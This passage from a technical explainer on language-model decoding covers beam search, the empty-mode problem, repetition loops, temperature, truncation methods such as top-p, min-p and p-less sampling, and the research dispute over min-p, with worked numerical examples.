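Beam search with width k processes k tokens per step, so it needs about k times the arithmetic of greedy decoding. Prefill happens only once because all the sequences share the prompt.

In the earlier example of Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, with a prompt of 8,192 tokens and a reply of 500, the KV cache for one sequence takes up 1.14 GB near the end of the reply. Four separate copies would need 4.56 GB. If the four sequences share the prompt's cache and each stores only its own 500 tokens, the total is 1.34 GB. Paged memory makes this easy, since several sequences can point to the same blocks. It also helps when two surviving candidates extend the same sequence, because the engine doesn't have to copy the cache they share.

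The extra time depends on how busy the server is. Each step reads the 16 GB of weights once for all four sequences, so even if it reads the prompt's cache four times, the minimum step time rises only from 5.1 to about 6.2 milliseconds. On a busy server, though, the four sequences take up places in the batch that other users' requests could fill.

Very wide beams take much longer to run and may find little more. In Stahlberg and Byrne's tests, beam search missed the most probable translation 57.7 percent of the time with a width of 10 and 53.6 percent with a width of 100, which took ten times as long. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses beams to look for text that a model has memorised. Widening the beam from 20 to 40 nearly doubled the running time and found only a handful of extra sequences.

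### Why the most probable reply can be a bad one

If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, and anyone who saw it would suspect a trick. Typical sequences contain about 60 heads. Each is less probable than 100 heads, but there are vastly more of them.

Similarly, in text, a sentence may have thousands of good translations that split the probability among them, so each can be less probable than a bad translation that has only one form. Length also lowers a translation's probability. If every token of a 20-token translation has probability 0.8, the whole translation has probability 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. An empty reply contains only the end-of-sequence token, so it is more probable than this translation if the model gives that token a probability of 0.02 at the start.

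### Evidence from machine translation

The classic experiments used translation systems trained on pairs of sentences, not general-purpose chat models. A moderate beam helped these systems. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) reports consistent gains of more than one BLEU point from well-tuned beam search. Surprisingly, wider beams did worse, a problem that researchers named the beam search curse.

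In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested University of Edinburgh translation systems at different beam widths on eight language pairs. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian, and in almost all cases wider beams than the best one reduced quality. Length normalisation raised the best width to between 30 and 50 for nearly all pairs and improved the best score for five of the eight, but quality still fell with wider beams. Koehn and Knowles attributed the decline mainly to shorter translations.

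Murray and Chiang pushed the width much further. These are their results for a Russian–English system:

| Beam width | 10 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, no correction | 24.9 | 23.8 | 23.3 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| Length relative to human translation | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| BLEU, length normalisation | 26.2 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 25.3 |
| BLEU, word reward | 26.5 | 26.6 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 25.7 |

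The uncorrected system returned nothing for 37.3 percent of sentences at a width of 1,000. With either correction, quality hardly changed up to a width of 150 and fell by only about a point at 1,000.

Even a beam of 1,000 is an approximation, so Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a program that finds the true mode. It takes the score of beam search's translation as a threshold and explores the alternatives, abandoning each one as soon as its score drops below the best complete translation so far. This loses nothing, because scores can't recover. They ran it on all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set:

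| Method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half the sentences, and for almost all sentences of over 40 tokens. A larger and better model reduced the overall share to 25.8 percent. Ordinary beam search had worked well partly because it failed to find the most probable translation.

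Eikema and Aziz (2020) asked in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* how much can be learned about a model from its mode, the output that maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding searches for. They trained systems to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence. On text like the training data, the beam search output appeared at least once among the 1,000 for 54 to 92 percent of sentences, depending on the system. For Sinhala and Nepali text from a different domain, it appeared for only 5 to 8 percent. Most sentences had no empty translations among the 1,000, and those that had any averaged about one.

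The random translations also matched human ones fairly well in length and word use, while beam search's translations matched less closely and were usually too short. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode is a poor basis for choosing a translation, and that its flaws are weak evidence against the model. But single random draws always scored worse on average than beam search, in one case 20.5 against 34.9 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to human translations. Eikema and Aziz recommend using the whole set of draws instead, for instance with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar to the others.

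### Repetition in open-ended text

Searching for probable text fails differently in stories and articles, which aren't constrained by a source text as translations are. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web pages. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method, and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

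Greedy decoding produced repetitive passages 73.66 percent of the time, compared with 28.94 percent for beam search with a width of 16 and 0.28 percent for human text. Wider beams reduced repetition, largely because their output was shorter. At a width of 64 or more, the highest-scoring continuation tended to be empty.

Holtzman and colleagues found that almost any phrase becomes more probable each time it repeats, so loops sustain themselves. Greedy decoding cannot escape a loop once the repeated token has become the most probable one. Plain sampling produced repetition only 0.22 percent of the time, but its text was often incoherent, so the researchers proposed top-p sampling.

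### Rival explanations

One explanation is that the models are wrong. Stahlberg and Byrne regard the empty translations as a serious model error, since a good model shouldn't give the highest probability to an empty string, which doesn't convey the meaning of a sentence. Murray and Chiang trace the error to the way a model assigns probability one token at a time. If it gives an opening too much probability, later steps can't correct this, because the probabilities of all continuations of that opening must add up to one.

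They illustrate this with the French "un hélicoptère" and a toy model that translates word by word. The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it generates the noun. Suppose it gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. After "a", the probability is split equally among "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird", so each translation gets 0.2. After "an", the only option is "autogyro", so "an autogyro" gets the full 0.4. Greedy decoding chooses "a" and gives a correct translation. A beam of width 2 finds the more probable "an autogyro", which is wrong. The end-of-sequence token is the extreme case, because nothing can follow it and so its probability is never split.

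Flaws in the training data could also produce bad modes. Some researchers blamed training pairs whose "translation" was just a copy of the source. Yang and colleagues object that such copies occur only in datasets of European languages, while their own Chinese–English system also suffered from the curse. A more general argument, from *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida and Goyal, 2023), is harder to dismiss: even a tiny amount of low-entropy noise in the data, meaning noise that takes only one or a few forms, can spoil the mode. Suppose 1 percent of the training translations are blank by mistake, and the other 99 percent are spread evenly over 1,000 good wordings. Each good wording then has a probability of 0.099 percent, so a blank is about ten times as probable as any of them. A model that learned this data perfectly would still have a blank as its most probable output.

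Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people try not to state the obvious, so they don't write the most predictable text. GPT-2 gave the tokens in human text a probability of about 8 percent (geometric mean), compared with 68 percent for the tokens chosen by beam search. On this view, better models won't fix the problem, because even a perfect model of human writing would give the highest probability to text that hardly anyone writes.

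For translation, length bias explains most of the loss in quality. Correcting for length brought Murray and Chiang's widest beam back up from 3.7 to over 25 BLEU points, which suggests that probable translations are not bad in general. Stahlberg and Byrne found a similar effect on the roughly half of their test set where they could do the calculation. When they forced exact search to produce translations of the same length as beam search, both scored 37.0. When they used the length of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9. Exact search with length normalisation reached only 36.4.

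Length can't explain the loops in open-ended text, and Holtzman and colleagues' account of them is more plausible, though probably overstated. Yoshida and Goyal found that the most probable text of a given length is more fluent and relevant than the overall mode. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) found that the modes of Meta's LLaMA models were still often empty, especially for open-ended prompts. When the mode of a model trained to follow instructions wasn't empty, it was usually of high quality. Probable text therefore seems a reasonable target when the prompt leaves little freedom and the software rules out degenerate replies.

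### More varied beams

Even with length correction, the sequences that beam search keeps often differ by only a word or two, so a beam width of 10 may yield ten slightly different wordings of one idea. Freitag and Al-Onaizan address this in *Beam Search Strategies for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) by limiting how many candidates may come from the same partial sequence.

The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes diverse beam search, which divides the beam into groups. At each step the groups choose one after another, and the method penalizes a later group's candidates for resembling the earlier groups' choices. With a width of 4 and two groups, the first group might keep two replies starting with "Charles". The penalty then makes the second group more likely to keep one starting with "Darwin". This produces a more varied list, which is useful if the final choice depends on something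 other than probability. If the software returns the most probable sequence on the list, the problems with the mode remain.

### Beam search with current models

Language models today usually sample their replies, and recent evidence gives little reason to use beam search for general questions. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested eight decoding methods, including beam search with widths of up to 3, on six benchmarks and models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Across different questions, more probable answers were often more likely to be correct, most clearly in mathematics. But switching to a method or setting that produced more probable answers didn't reliably raise accuracy, and among several answers to the same question, the more probable ones weren't consistently better. This is probably because a high probability partly indicates an easy question,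 and changing the decoding method doesn't make a question easier.

Longer searches can do harm. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, applied beam search to whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. They sampled several possible next steps and kept those that the model itself found most probable. On 5,975 questions, widening the beam from 1 to 4 left the accuracy of a Qwen model almost unchanged, and it lowered that of a Llama model by 5.4 points and a Mistral model by 3.9. When a score is only a rough guide to quality, a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad step with a luckily high score. (Scores from a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps did improve accuracy.)

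Beam search is still common in translation. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) compared a beam of width 5 with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 on TowerInstruct-7B, a language model specialised in translation. Beam search did better on all eight quality scores, by between 0.2 and 9.9 points, although sampling was about 1.5 times as fast. Sampling used only a single random draw, so the result is little evidence of how beam search compares with choosing among many draws. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, cite evidence that using a quality metric to pick from a pool of candidates brings translations closer to human preferences than greedy decoding or beam search does.

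The best beam width also depends on the language. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza, 2026) tested widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7 for translating from English into 124 languages with NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model. About half of the languages benefited from a width of 7. Hirak and colleagues couldn't predict which ones from features such as word order, so a developer serving many languages would have to test each one.

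Speech recognition systems use beam search to produce a list of likely transcripts for another program to choose from. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes a competition entry that did this. For live translation, however, both greedy decoding and beam search broke down when the team removed the rules that controlled when the system committed to its output. Beam search also suits output under strict constraints, because the software can drop any partial sequence that can no longer satisfy them and continue with the others. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) uses the sequences in the beam to estimate a model's uncertainty.

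The engine vLLM supports beam search, but Zenn and Geiping point out that its version adds length normalisation. It can therefore return a different reply from a textbook implementation with the same width. Users of hosted models depend on what the provider offers. To run beam search themselves, they would need token probabilities and a way to continue several partial replies. The obvious way to continue a partial reply is to send it as a prefill, which some services reject.

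### Greedy decoding and reasoning loops

Greedy decoding remains popular for tests and short factual answers, but it can make models that generate long reasoning repeat themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open-weight reasoning models on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76 percent of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37 percent. Ordinary instruction-following models rarely looped.

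Training seems to matter as well as size. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of QwQ-32B, looped in 30 percent of responses under greedy decoding, while QwQ-32B looped in 4 percent. A perfect imitation would loop no more than the original, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning. Harder problems also caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its responses to the hardest problems and 13 percent of its responses to the easiest.

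They propose a mechanism similar to the helicopter example. Suppose that at a certain point the training texts make progress 70 percent of the time and restate a known fact 30 percent of the time. The right way to make progress depends on the problem, and the small model can't distinguish the correct step from four others. Training then leads it to assign each of the five steps a probability of 0.7 / 5 = 0.14 and the restatement 0.3. Greedy decoding picks the restatement because it is the most probable option, which leads back to almost the same point, where it picks the restatement again. Sampling would try one of the five steps 70 percent of the time.

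Developers of reasoning models therefore usually recommend a temperature between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Pipis and colleagues call this a stopgap. At higher temperatures the small models mostly stopped looping, but their responses were still considerably longer than those of the model they had learned from, because randomness doesn't improve a model's ability to identify the right step.

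## Sampling with temperature and truncation

Sampling can break the repetitive loops that greedy decoding can get stuck in, but it can also pick a token that makes no sense. Developers balance diversity and coherence with settings that change the next-token distribution before the software draws from it. Temperature makes the whole distribution sharper or flatter, truncation removes unlikely tokens, and penalties make tokens that have already appeared less likely.

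### Temperature

Temperature, T, divides every logit before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

For the question about *The Origin of Species*, with logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1, this gives:

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 0.865 | 0.644 | 0.455 |
| Darwin | 0.117 | 0.237 | 0.276 |
| The | 0.016 | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| Alfred | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.102 |

The ranking of tokens by probability stays the same at every temperature. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is why people call greedy decoding "temperature zero". As T grows, the probabilities become more equal.

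High temperatures are riskier than this small example suggests, because a real vocabulary has a long tail of unlikely tokens. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) notes that the softmax gives even unrealistic tokens some probability. Dividing the logits by the temperature T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, one sensible token has a probability of 99.5 percent and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the rest equally. At a temperature of 0.7, the nonsensical tokens' combined share falls to 0.0005 percent. At 1.5 it rises to 52 percent, and at 2 to 94 percent.

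### Four ways to truncate

Truncation keeps a set V of tokens and removes the rest. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ∈V pⱼ

The main methods differ in how they choose V:

- Top-k keeps the k tokens with the highest probabilities.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, goes down the ranking until the kept tokens' probabilities add up to at least p.
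- Min-p keeps every token with pᵢ ≥ m × p_max, where p_max is the top token's probability and m is the setting.
- Locally typical sampling ranks tokens by |−log pᵢ − H|, where H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, and goes down this ranking until the probabilities add up to at least τ.

If the software applies the temperature first, they keep these tokens:

| Method | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | Charles, Darwin | Charles, Darwin |
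| Top-p, p = 0.9 | Charles, Darwin, The | All four |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | Charles, Darwin, The | All four |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.9 | Charles, Darwin, The | All four |

At a temperature of 2, the probabilities of the first three tokens add up to 0.898, just short of the 0.9 threshold, so top-p also includes "Alfred". Min-p's cutoff is 0.064 at a temperature of 1 and 0.046 at 2.

Top-p and min-p agree here, but they can differ greatly when the tail is long. Min-p keeps the tokens whose logits are within T × ln(1/m) of the highest one. With m = 0.1, this margin is 2.3 at a temperature of 1 and 4.6 at a temperature of 2, no matter how many other tokens there are. In the example with 50,000 nonsensical tokens, at a temperature of 2, top-p 0.9 keeps more than 44,000 of them to reach 90 percent. Min-p 0.1 removes them all, because each is about 3,000 times less likely than the sensible token.

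*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced min-p, tests a model on a sentence saying that rainbows result from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The model gave "light" a probability of 98.3 percent, which a temperature of 3 reduced to 34.4 percent. Top-p raised the probability of "light" only to 38.2 percent, because top-p also kept words such as "water" and "moisture". Min-p kept only "light" and "sunlight", which raised "light" to 80.9 percent.

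Locally typical sampling is based on the same idea as the biased coin example, in which the most probable sequence of tosses is very untypical. A token's surprise is −log pᵢ, and the entropy H is the average surprise. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Locally Typical Sampling* that people choose words that carry close to the expected amount of information. The method keeps the tokens whose surprise is closest to H, so it can delete the most probable token. At a temperature of 1, the surprise of "Darwin" is slightly closer to the average than that of "Charles", so a τ of 0.2 would leave only "Darwin". In tests on summaries and stories, Meister and colleagues found quality comparable to that of top-k and top-p, with less repetition.

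### Two errors a cutoff can make

A loose cutoff can keep tokens that lead to a bad reply, while a strict one can remove good alternatives. Top-k with k = 2 removes both "Alfred", which would probably lead to the wrong naturalist, Alfred Russel Wallace, and "The", which could start a correct answer such as "The English naturalist Charles Darwin".

Holtzman and colleagues, who proposed top-p, put the number of sensible next tokens at anywhere from one to a thousand, so any fixed k will be too small at some steps or too large at others. A small k makes text bland where there are many good options, while a large k lets in bad tokens where there are few, and rescaling then makes those bad tokens more likely than they were before truncation.

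Small risks add up over a long reply. If every token has an independent chance ε of derailing it, the chance that this happens at least once in n tokens is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ:

| Risk per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 63.4% | 99.3% | about 100% |

These figures are only a rough guide, because the actual risk varies and models sometimes recover from a bad token. But they show why a setting that works for one-line answers can fail on long ones.

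The effect of truncation also compounds over the length of a reply. If a cutoff removes 5 percent of the probability at every step, the 100-token replies that remain possible had a total probability of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent, before truncation. Many of the lost replies contained a bad token, but many others were fine.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give a theoretical reason for accepting this loss. They prove that removing all tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability, meaning it could really come next. Intuitively, if a model never gives an impossible token more than a certain probability, every token above that limit must be possible. The guarantee covers only the first kind of error, and a threshold high enough to provide it may remove many good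 tokens.

### Penalties for repetition

Penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Let cᵢ be the number of times token i has occurred so far. A frequency penalty f grows with each occurrence, while a presence penalty a applies once, however often the token has occurred:

z′ᵢ = zᵢ − f × cᵢ − a (if cᵢ > 0)

If "Charles" has already occurred three times, with f = 0.5 and a = 1, its logit falls from 2 to 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5. At a temperature of 1, its probability falls from 64 to 13 percent.

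The repetition penalty r works by division instead. In its usual form, it changes the logit of any token that has already appeared to

z′ᵢ = zᵢ / r if zᵢ is positive, or zᵢ × r if it is negative

This makes the penalty's strength depend on the size of the logits, although only the differences between them affect the probabilities. With r = 1.2, the penalty lowers a logit of 2 to 1.67, which leaves "Charles" at 56 percent. If all four logits were 10 higher, the penalty would lower 12 to 10, which would leave "Charles" at 20 percent. The same value of r can therefore have a much stronger effect in one model than in another.

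All three penalties also affect tokens that a text needs to repeat, such as "the", a character's name or the brackets in code. The frequency penalty is the riskiest in long replies because it grows each time a token occurs. With f = 0.5, a token that has occurred 20 times has its logit lowered by 10, which makes it about 22,000 times less likely relative to tokens that haven't appeared.

### Why the order matters

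Two programs with the same settings can sample from different distributions if they apply temperature and truncation in a different order. With a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.9, applying the temperature first keeps all four tokens and gives "Alfred" a 10.2 percent chance. Truncating first removes "Alfred", and the temperature then gives the other three tokens 50.6, 30.7 and 18.6 percent. The order also matters for min-p and locally typical sampling, but not for top-k, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

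Penalties change the ranking. In the example with f = 0.5 and a = 1, applying the penalties before top-k 2 leaves "Darwin" and "The", while applying them afterwards leaves "Darwin" and "Charles". Temperature also rescales any penalty applied before it, so subtracting 1 from a logit has half the effect at temperature 2 and twice the effect at 0.5.

Nguyen and colleagues report that Hugging Face's transformers library applied temperature after truncation, while the vLLM engine applied it before. They discovered this only after running a study with human readers. Developers who move a model from one engine to another should check the order of these steps as well as the settings.

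### The first evidence for top-p

Holtzman and colleagues tested top-p in 2019 on GPT-2 Large, in the same experiment on continuing web pages that showed greedy decoding repeating itself. They wanted text about as predictable as human writing. They measured predictability by perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

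They also used HUSE, a score that combines quality and diversity. It measures how hard it is for a classifier to tell machine text from human text using the model's probabilities and people's ratings of how typical the text seems, with higher scores being better.

| Method | Perplexity | Repetitive passages | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
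| Sampling, T = 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, T = 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Top-p had the best HUSE score and the perplexity closest to that of human text, but top-k with k = 640 was almost as good. The choice of k made far more difference than the choice between top-k and top-p. Truncated methods at first had HUSE scores close to zero, even though people liked their text, because they give most human sentences a probability of zero. Holtzman and colleagues mixed 10 percent of the original distribution back in to get usable scores. The results explain why top-p became popular, but they come from a model that wasn't trained to follow instructions, so they are a weak guide to settings for current models.

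### Comparing methods at equal risk

A new method can appear better simply because its inventors tuned it more carefully. Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2024), in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, tried to remove this advantage. They arranged sentences from the English Wikipedia into a tree in which each branch leads from the beginning of a sentence to all the words that follow it somewhere in the encyclopedia. For each of 593 sentence beginnings, they worked out how far down the model's ranking a cutoff would have to go to include all these words. Call the number of tokens in this ideal set N. If a method keeps n tokens,

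recall = min(n / N, 1)

risk = max(n / N − 1, 0)

If N is 40, keeping 30 tokens gives a recall of 0.75 and no risk, while keeping 80 gives a recall of 1 and a risk of 1. Zhou and colleagues adjusted each method until its average risk was 1, 5 or 15, then compared average recall. These are the results for Llama 3 70B at a risk of 5:

| Method | Setting | Average recall | Variation in risk (standard error) |
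|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive sampling | 0.00014 | 0.353 | 0.787 |
| Mirostat | 5.91 | 0.332 | 0.708 |
| Top-k | 60 | 0.295 | 0.581 |
| Eta-sampling | 0.014 | 0.295 | 2.231 |
| Top-p | 0.758 | 0.237 | 2.386 |

Adaptive sampling tracks how the distribution's entropy changes as the cutoff moves, Mirostat steers the text towards a target level of surprise, and eta-sampling bases its probability threshold partly on entropy. Surprisingly, top-p did worse than plain top-k in most of the tests. Its risk varied widely between sentence beginnings, so it probably kept far too many tokens for some and too few for others. For some models, though, top-p overtook top-k at the highest risk level. With Llama 2 70B, its recall was 0.468, compared with 0.375 for top-k.

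The ranking arises partly because the measure counts tokens and ignores their probabilities, so a token with a one-in-a-million chance adds as much risk as one with a 1 percent chance. Top-p keeps many one-in-a-million tokens, most of which will never appear in a reply. Zhou and colleagues count tokens deliberately, because word frequencies in Wikipedia are a poor guide to how good a word is and because anyone can change the probabilities at will by adjusting the temperature. They also checked the measure against TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. At a risk of 5, GPT-2 XL answered 43.6 percent correctly with top-k and 37.8 percent with top-p, which agrees with the ranking, but it scored 42.1 percent without any truncation. A method's recall is therefore some indication of its flexibility, but it doesn't establish that truncation improves answers. Zhou and colleagues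 didn't test min-p or locally typical sampling.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was among the highest-rated submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Part of the evidence was accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent:

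| Method | T = 0 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 84.9 | 81.5 | 75.2 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 80.4 | 48.4 | 0.1 |
| Min-p, m = 0.05 | 84.9 | 83.3 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 32.2 |

Min-p had a large advantage at temperatures of 1.5 and 2, as its formula would lead one to expect, and almost none at 1 or below. Accuracy was highest at temperature zero, where truncation makes no difference. (With m = 0.1, the paper gives this model and a smaller one exactly the same scores at temperatures of 1.5, 2 and 3, which looks like a copying error.)

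On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral 7B scored 26.3 percent with min-p at a temperature of 2, compared with 6.5 percent with top-p. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent, and the min-p result mainly shows that the model could still produce a readable answer at that temperature.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that it didn't support the claims. They began with the human study, in which 54 readers rated the quality and diversity of stories from 1 to 10. The original paper had left out a third of the scores, those for sampling without truncation, and had pooled all conditions into a single statistical test. Half of these conditions compared min-p with top-p at p = 0.1, a setting so strict that it is close to greedy decoding and produced very similar stories.

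Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests on the other half, comparing min-p with top-p and with untruncated sampling. Min-p was significantly better at the 5 percent level in five of the tests, but in only one after a correction for running 12. More readers said they preferred untruncated sampling than said they preferred min-p.

The reanalysis also included a much larger test on GSM8K, covering nine models, each with and without instruction training, at 31 temperatures and with up to six settings per method. To give every method the same amount of tuning, Schaeffer and colleagues picked the same number of configurations at random for each, recorded the best score, and repeated this 150 times. Schaeffer (2025) reports in a blog post, also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, that the choice of method made little difference for 15 of the 18 model versions, and that top-p was better for the other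 three. When the team reran the test with a prompt format that the min-p researchers considered correct, min-p scored highest for two Gemma models.

For a third line of evidence, Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to compare stories generated with min-p and top-p against stories from untruncated sampling at a temperature of 1. The best length-adjusted win rate was 58.1 percent for min-p, at a temperature of 1.5, and 54.7 percent for top-p, each with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Their table also lists a second run of the winning min-p configuration, with a different random seed, at 53.8 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues add that min-p received about twice as much tuning as top-p. The difference between the two methods is too small to establish that min-p is better.

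Nguyen and colleagues responded by revising their paper. They added the missing scores and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p, which rested on a search with many false positives. They also ran a second human study using vLLM, which applies the temperature before truncation. Readers now rated one complete story per condition instead of three short samples, with instructions to mark down incoherent text. These are the quality scores:

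| Method | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 6.67 | 7.37 | 1.23 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 7.20 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | 7.57 | 7.50 | 5.80 |
| Min-p, m = 0.05 | 7.33 | 6.03 | 1.27 |

Nguyen and colleagues think this confirms that min-p keeps text coherent where other methods fail. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p has a clear advantage only in conditions where it scores lower than it does elsewhere. They also believe that one of min-p's published diversity scores, 7.80, should be 5.80.

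Nguyen and colleagues attribute the smaller differences in their first study to the order of operations. This can't be the whole explanation, because the order shouldn't matter for sampling without truncation, yet its score at a temperature of 3 fell from 6.83 in the first study to 1.00 in the later one. The new instructions or some hidden default setting in the first study probably contributed.

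The two sides are partly answering different questions. Taking the best score from many temperatures shows how good each method can be, and on mathematics the best temperatures are low ones, where min-p has little effect. Nguyen and colleagues compare methods at fixed temperatures because users often choose a temperature first. Their data support the narrow claim that, at typical settings, performance degrades less at high temperatures with min-p than with top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures. Neither side has shown that raising the temperature and adding min-p produces better text than using a moderate temperature.

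How well a truncation method tolerates high temperatures depends on how strict its cutoff is. In another test by Nguyen and colleagues, at a temperature of 2, Mistral 7B solved 30.4 percent of the GSM8K problems with top-p 0.5 and top-k 10 combined, and 6.2 percent with min-p at its usual setting. Min-p with m = 0.7 reached 40.7 percent, about the same as greedy decoding, which reached 39.4 percent. At that setting, min-p keeps a token only if it is at least 70 percent as likely as the most likely token, so the cutoff removes most of the randomness that the temperature added.

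### Truncation without a setting

A newer method removes the need to choose a cutoff. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, keep every token whose probability is at least

L = Σⱼ pⱼ²

This is the probability that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. It is high when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens and low when many tokens are plausible, and it adjusts to the temperature automatically.

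Tan and colleagues tested three models on four sets of mathematics and reasoning questions at temperatures from 0.5 to 2, and averaged accuracy over that range. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B averaged 56.2 percent with p-less sampling, 52.3 with min-p and 43.8 with top-p. The gaps were smaller for Llama 3 70B, which averaged 93.2, 92.4 and 87.0 percent with the same methods, and min-p was slightly ahead for this model on two of the other question sets.

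P-less sampling truncates strictly. In the *Origin of Species* example, the threshold L is 0.479 at a temperature of 1 and 0.322 at 2, and only "Charles" is kept at either temperature. Whenever one token has more than half the probability, p-less sampling keeps only that token. If the top token has probability p > 0.5, any other token has a probability q of at most 1 − p. Then q(1 − q) is at most p(1 − p), which is less than p², so q is less than p² + q², which is at most L. Much of the method's stability at high temperatures therefore comes from behaving like greedy decoding whenever one token has most of the probability.

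Tan and colleagues reply that p-less sampling does much better than greedy decoding at creative writing, where probabilities are more spread out. In their story test with Llama 2 7B, p-less sampling had a win rate of 65.6 percent at a temperature of 2, compared with 48.9 percent for min-p. At a temperature of 1, its win rate was 55.1 percent, the lowest of the seven methods. The test used only one story for each of 100 prompts, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. On one set of science questions, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increased a measure of how varied p-less sampling's wording was from 0.63 to only 0.64, and min-p showed the same small rise. A strict cutoff may therefore cancel most of the variety that users try to gain by raising the temperature.

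## Generating several replies and selecting one

Variety is useful when software generates several replies to the same prompt and keeps one, because a second attempt helps only if it can differ from the first. The software can choose by taking a vote, comparing the replies or scoring them. Picking a good reply is usually harder than generating a pool that contains one.

### The chance of at least one success

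Suppose each reply is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All k replies are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each reply independently has a 20 percent chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 67 percent with five replies and 99 percent with 20. Researchers use the term coverage, or pass@k, for the share of problems with at least one correct reply among k attempts.

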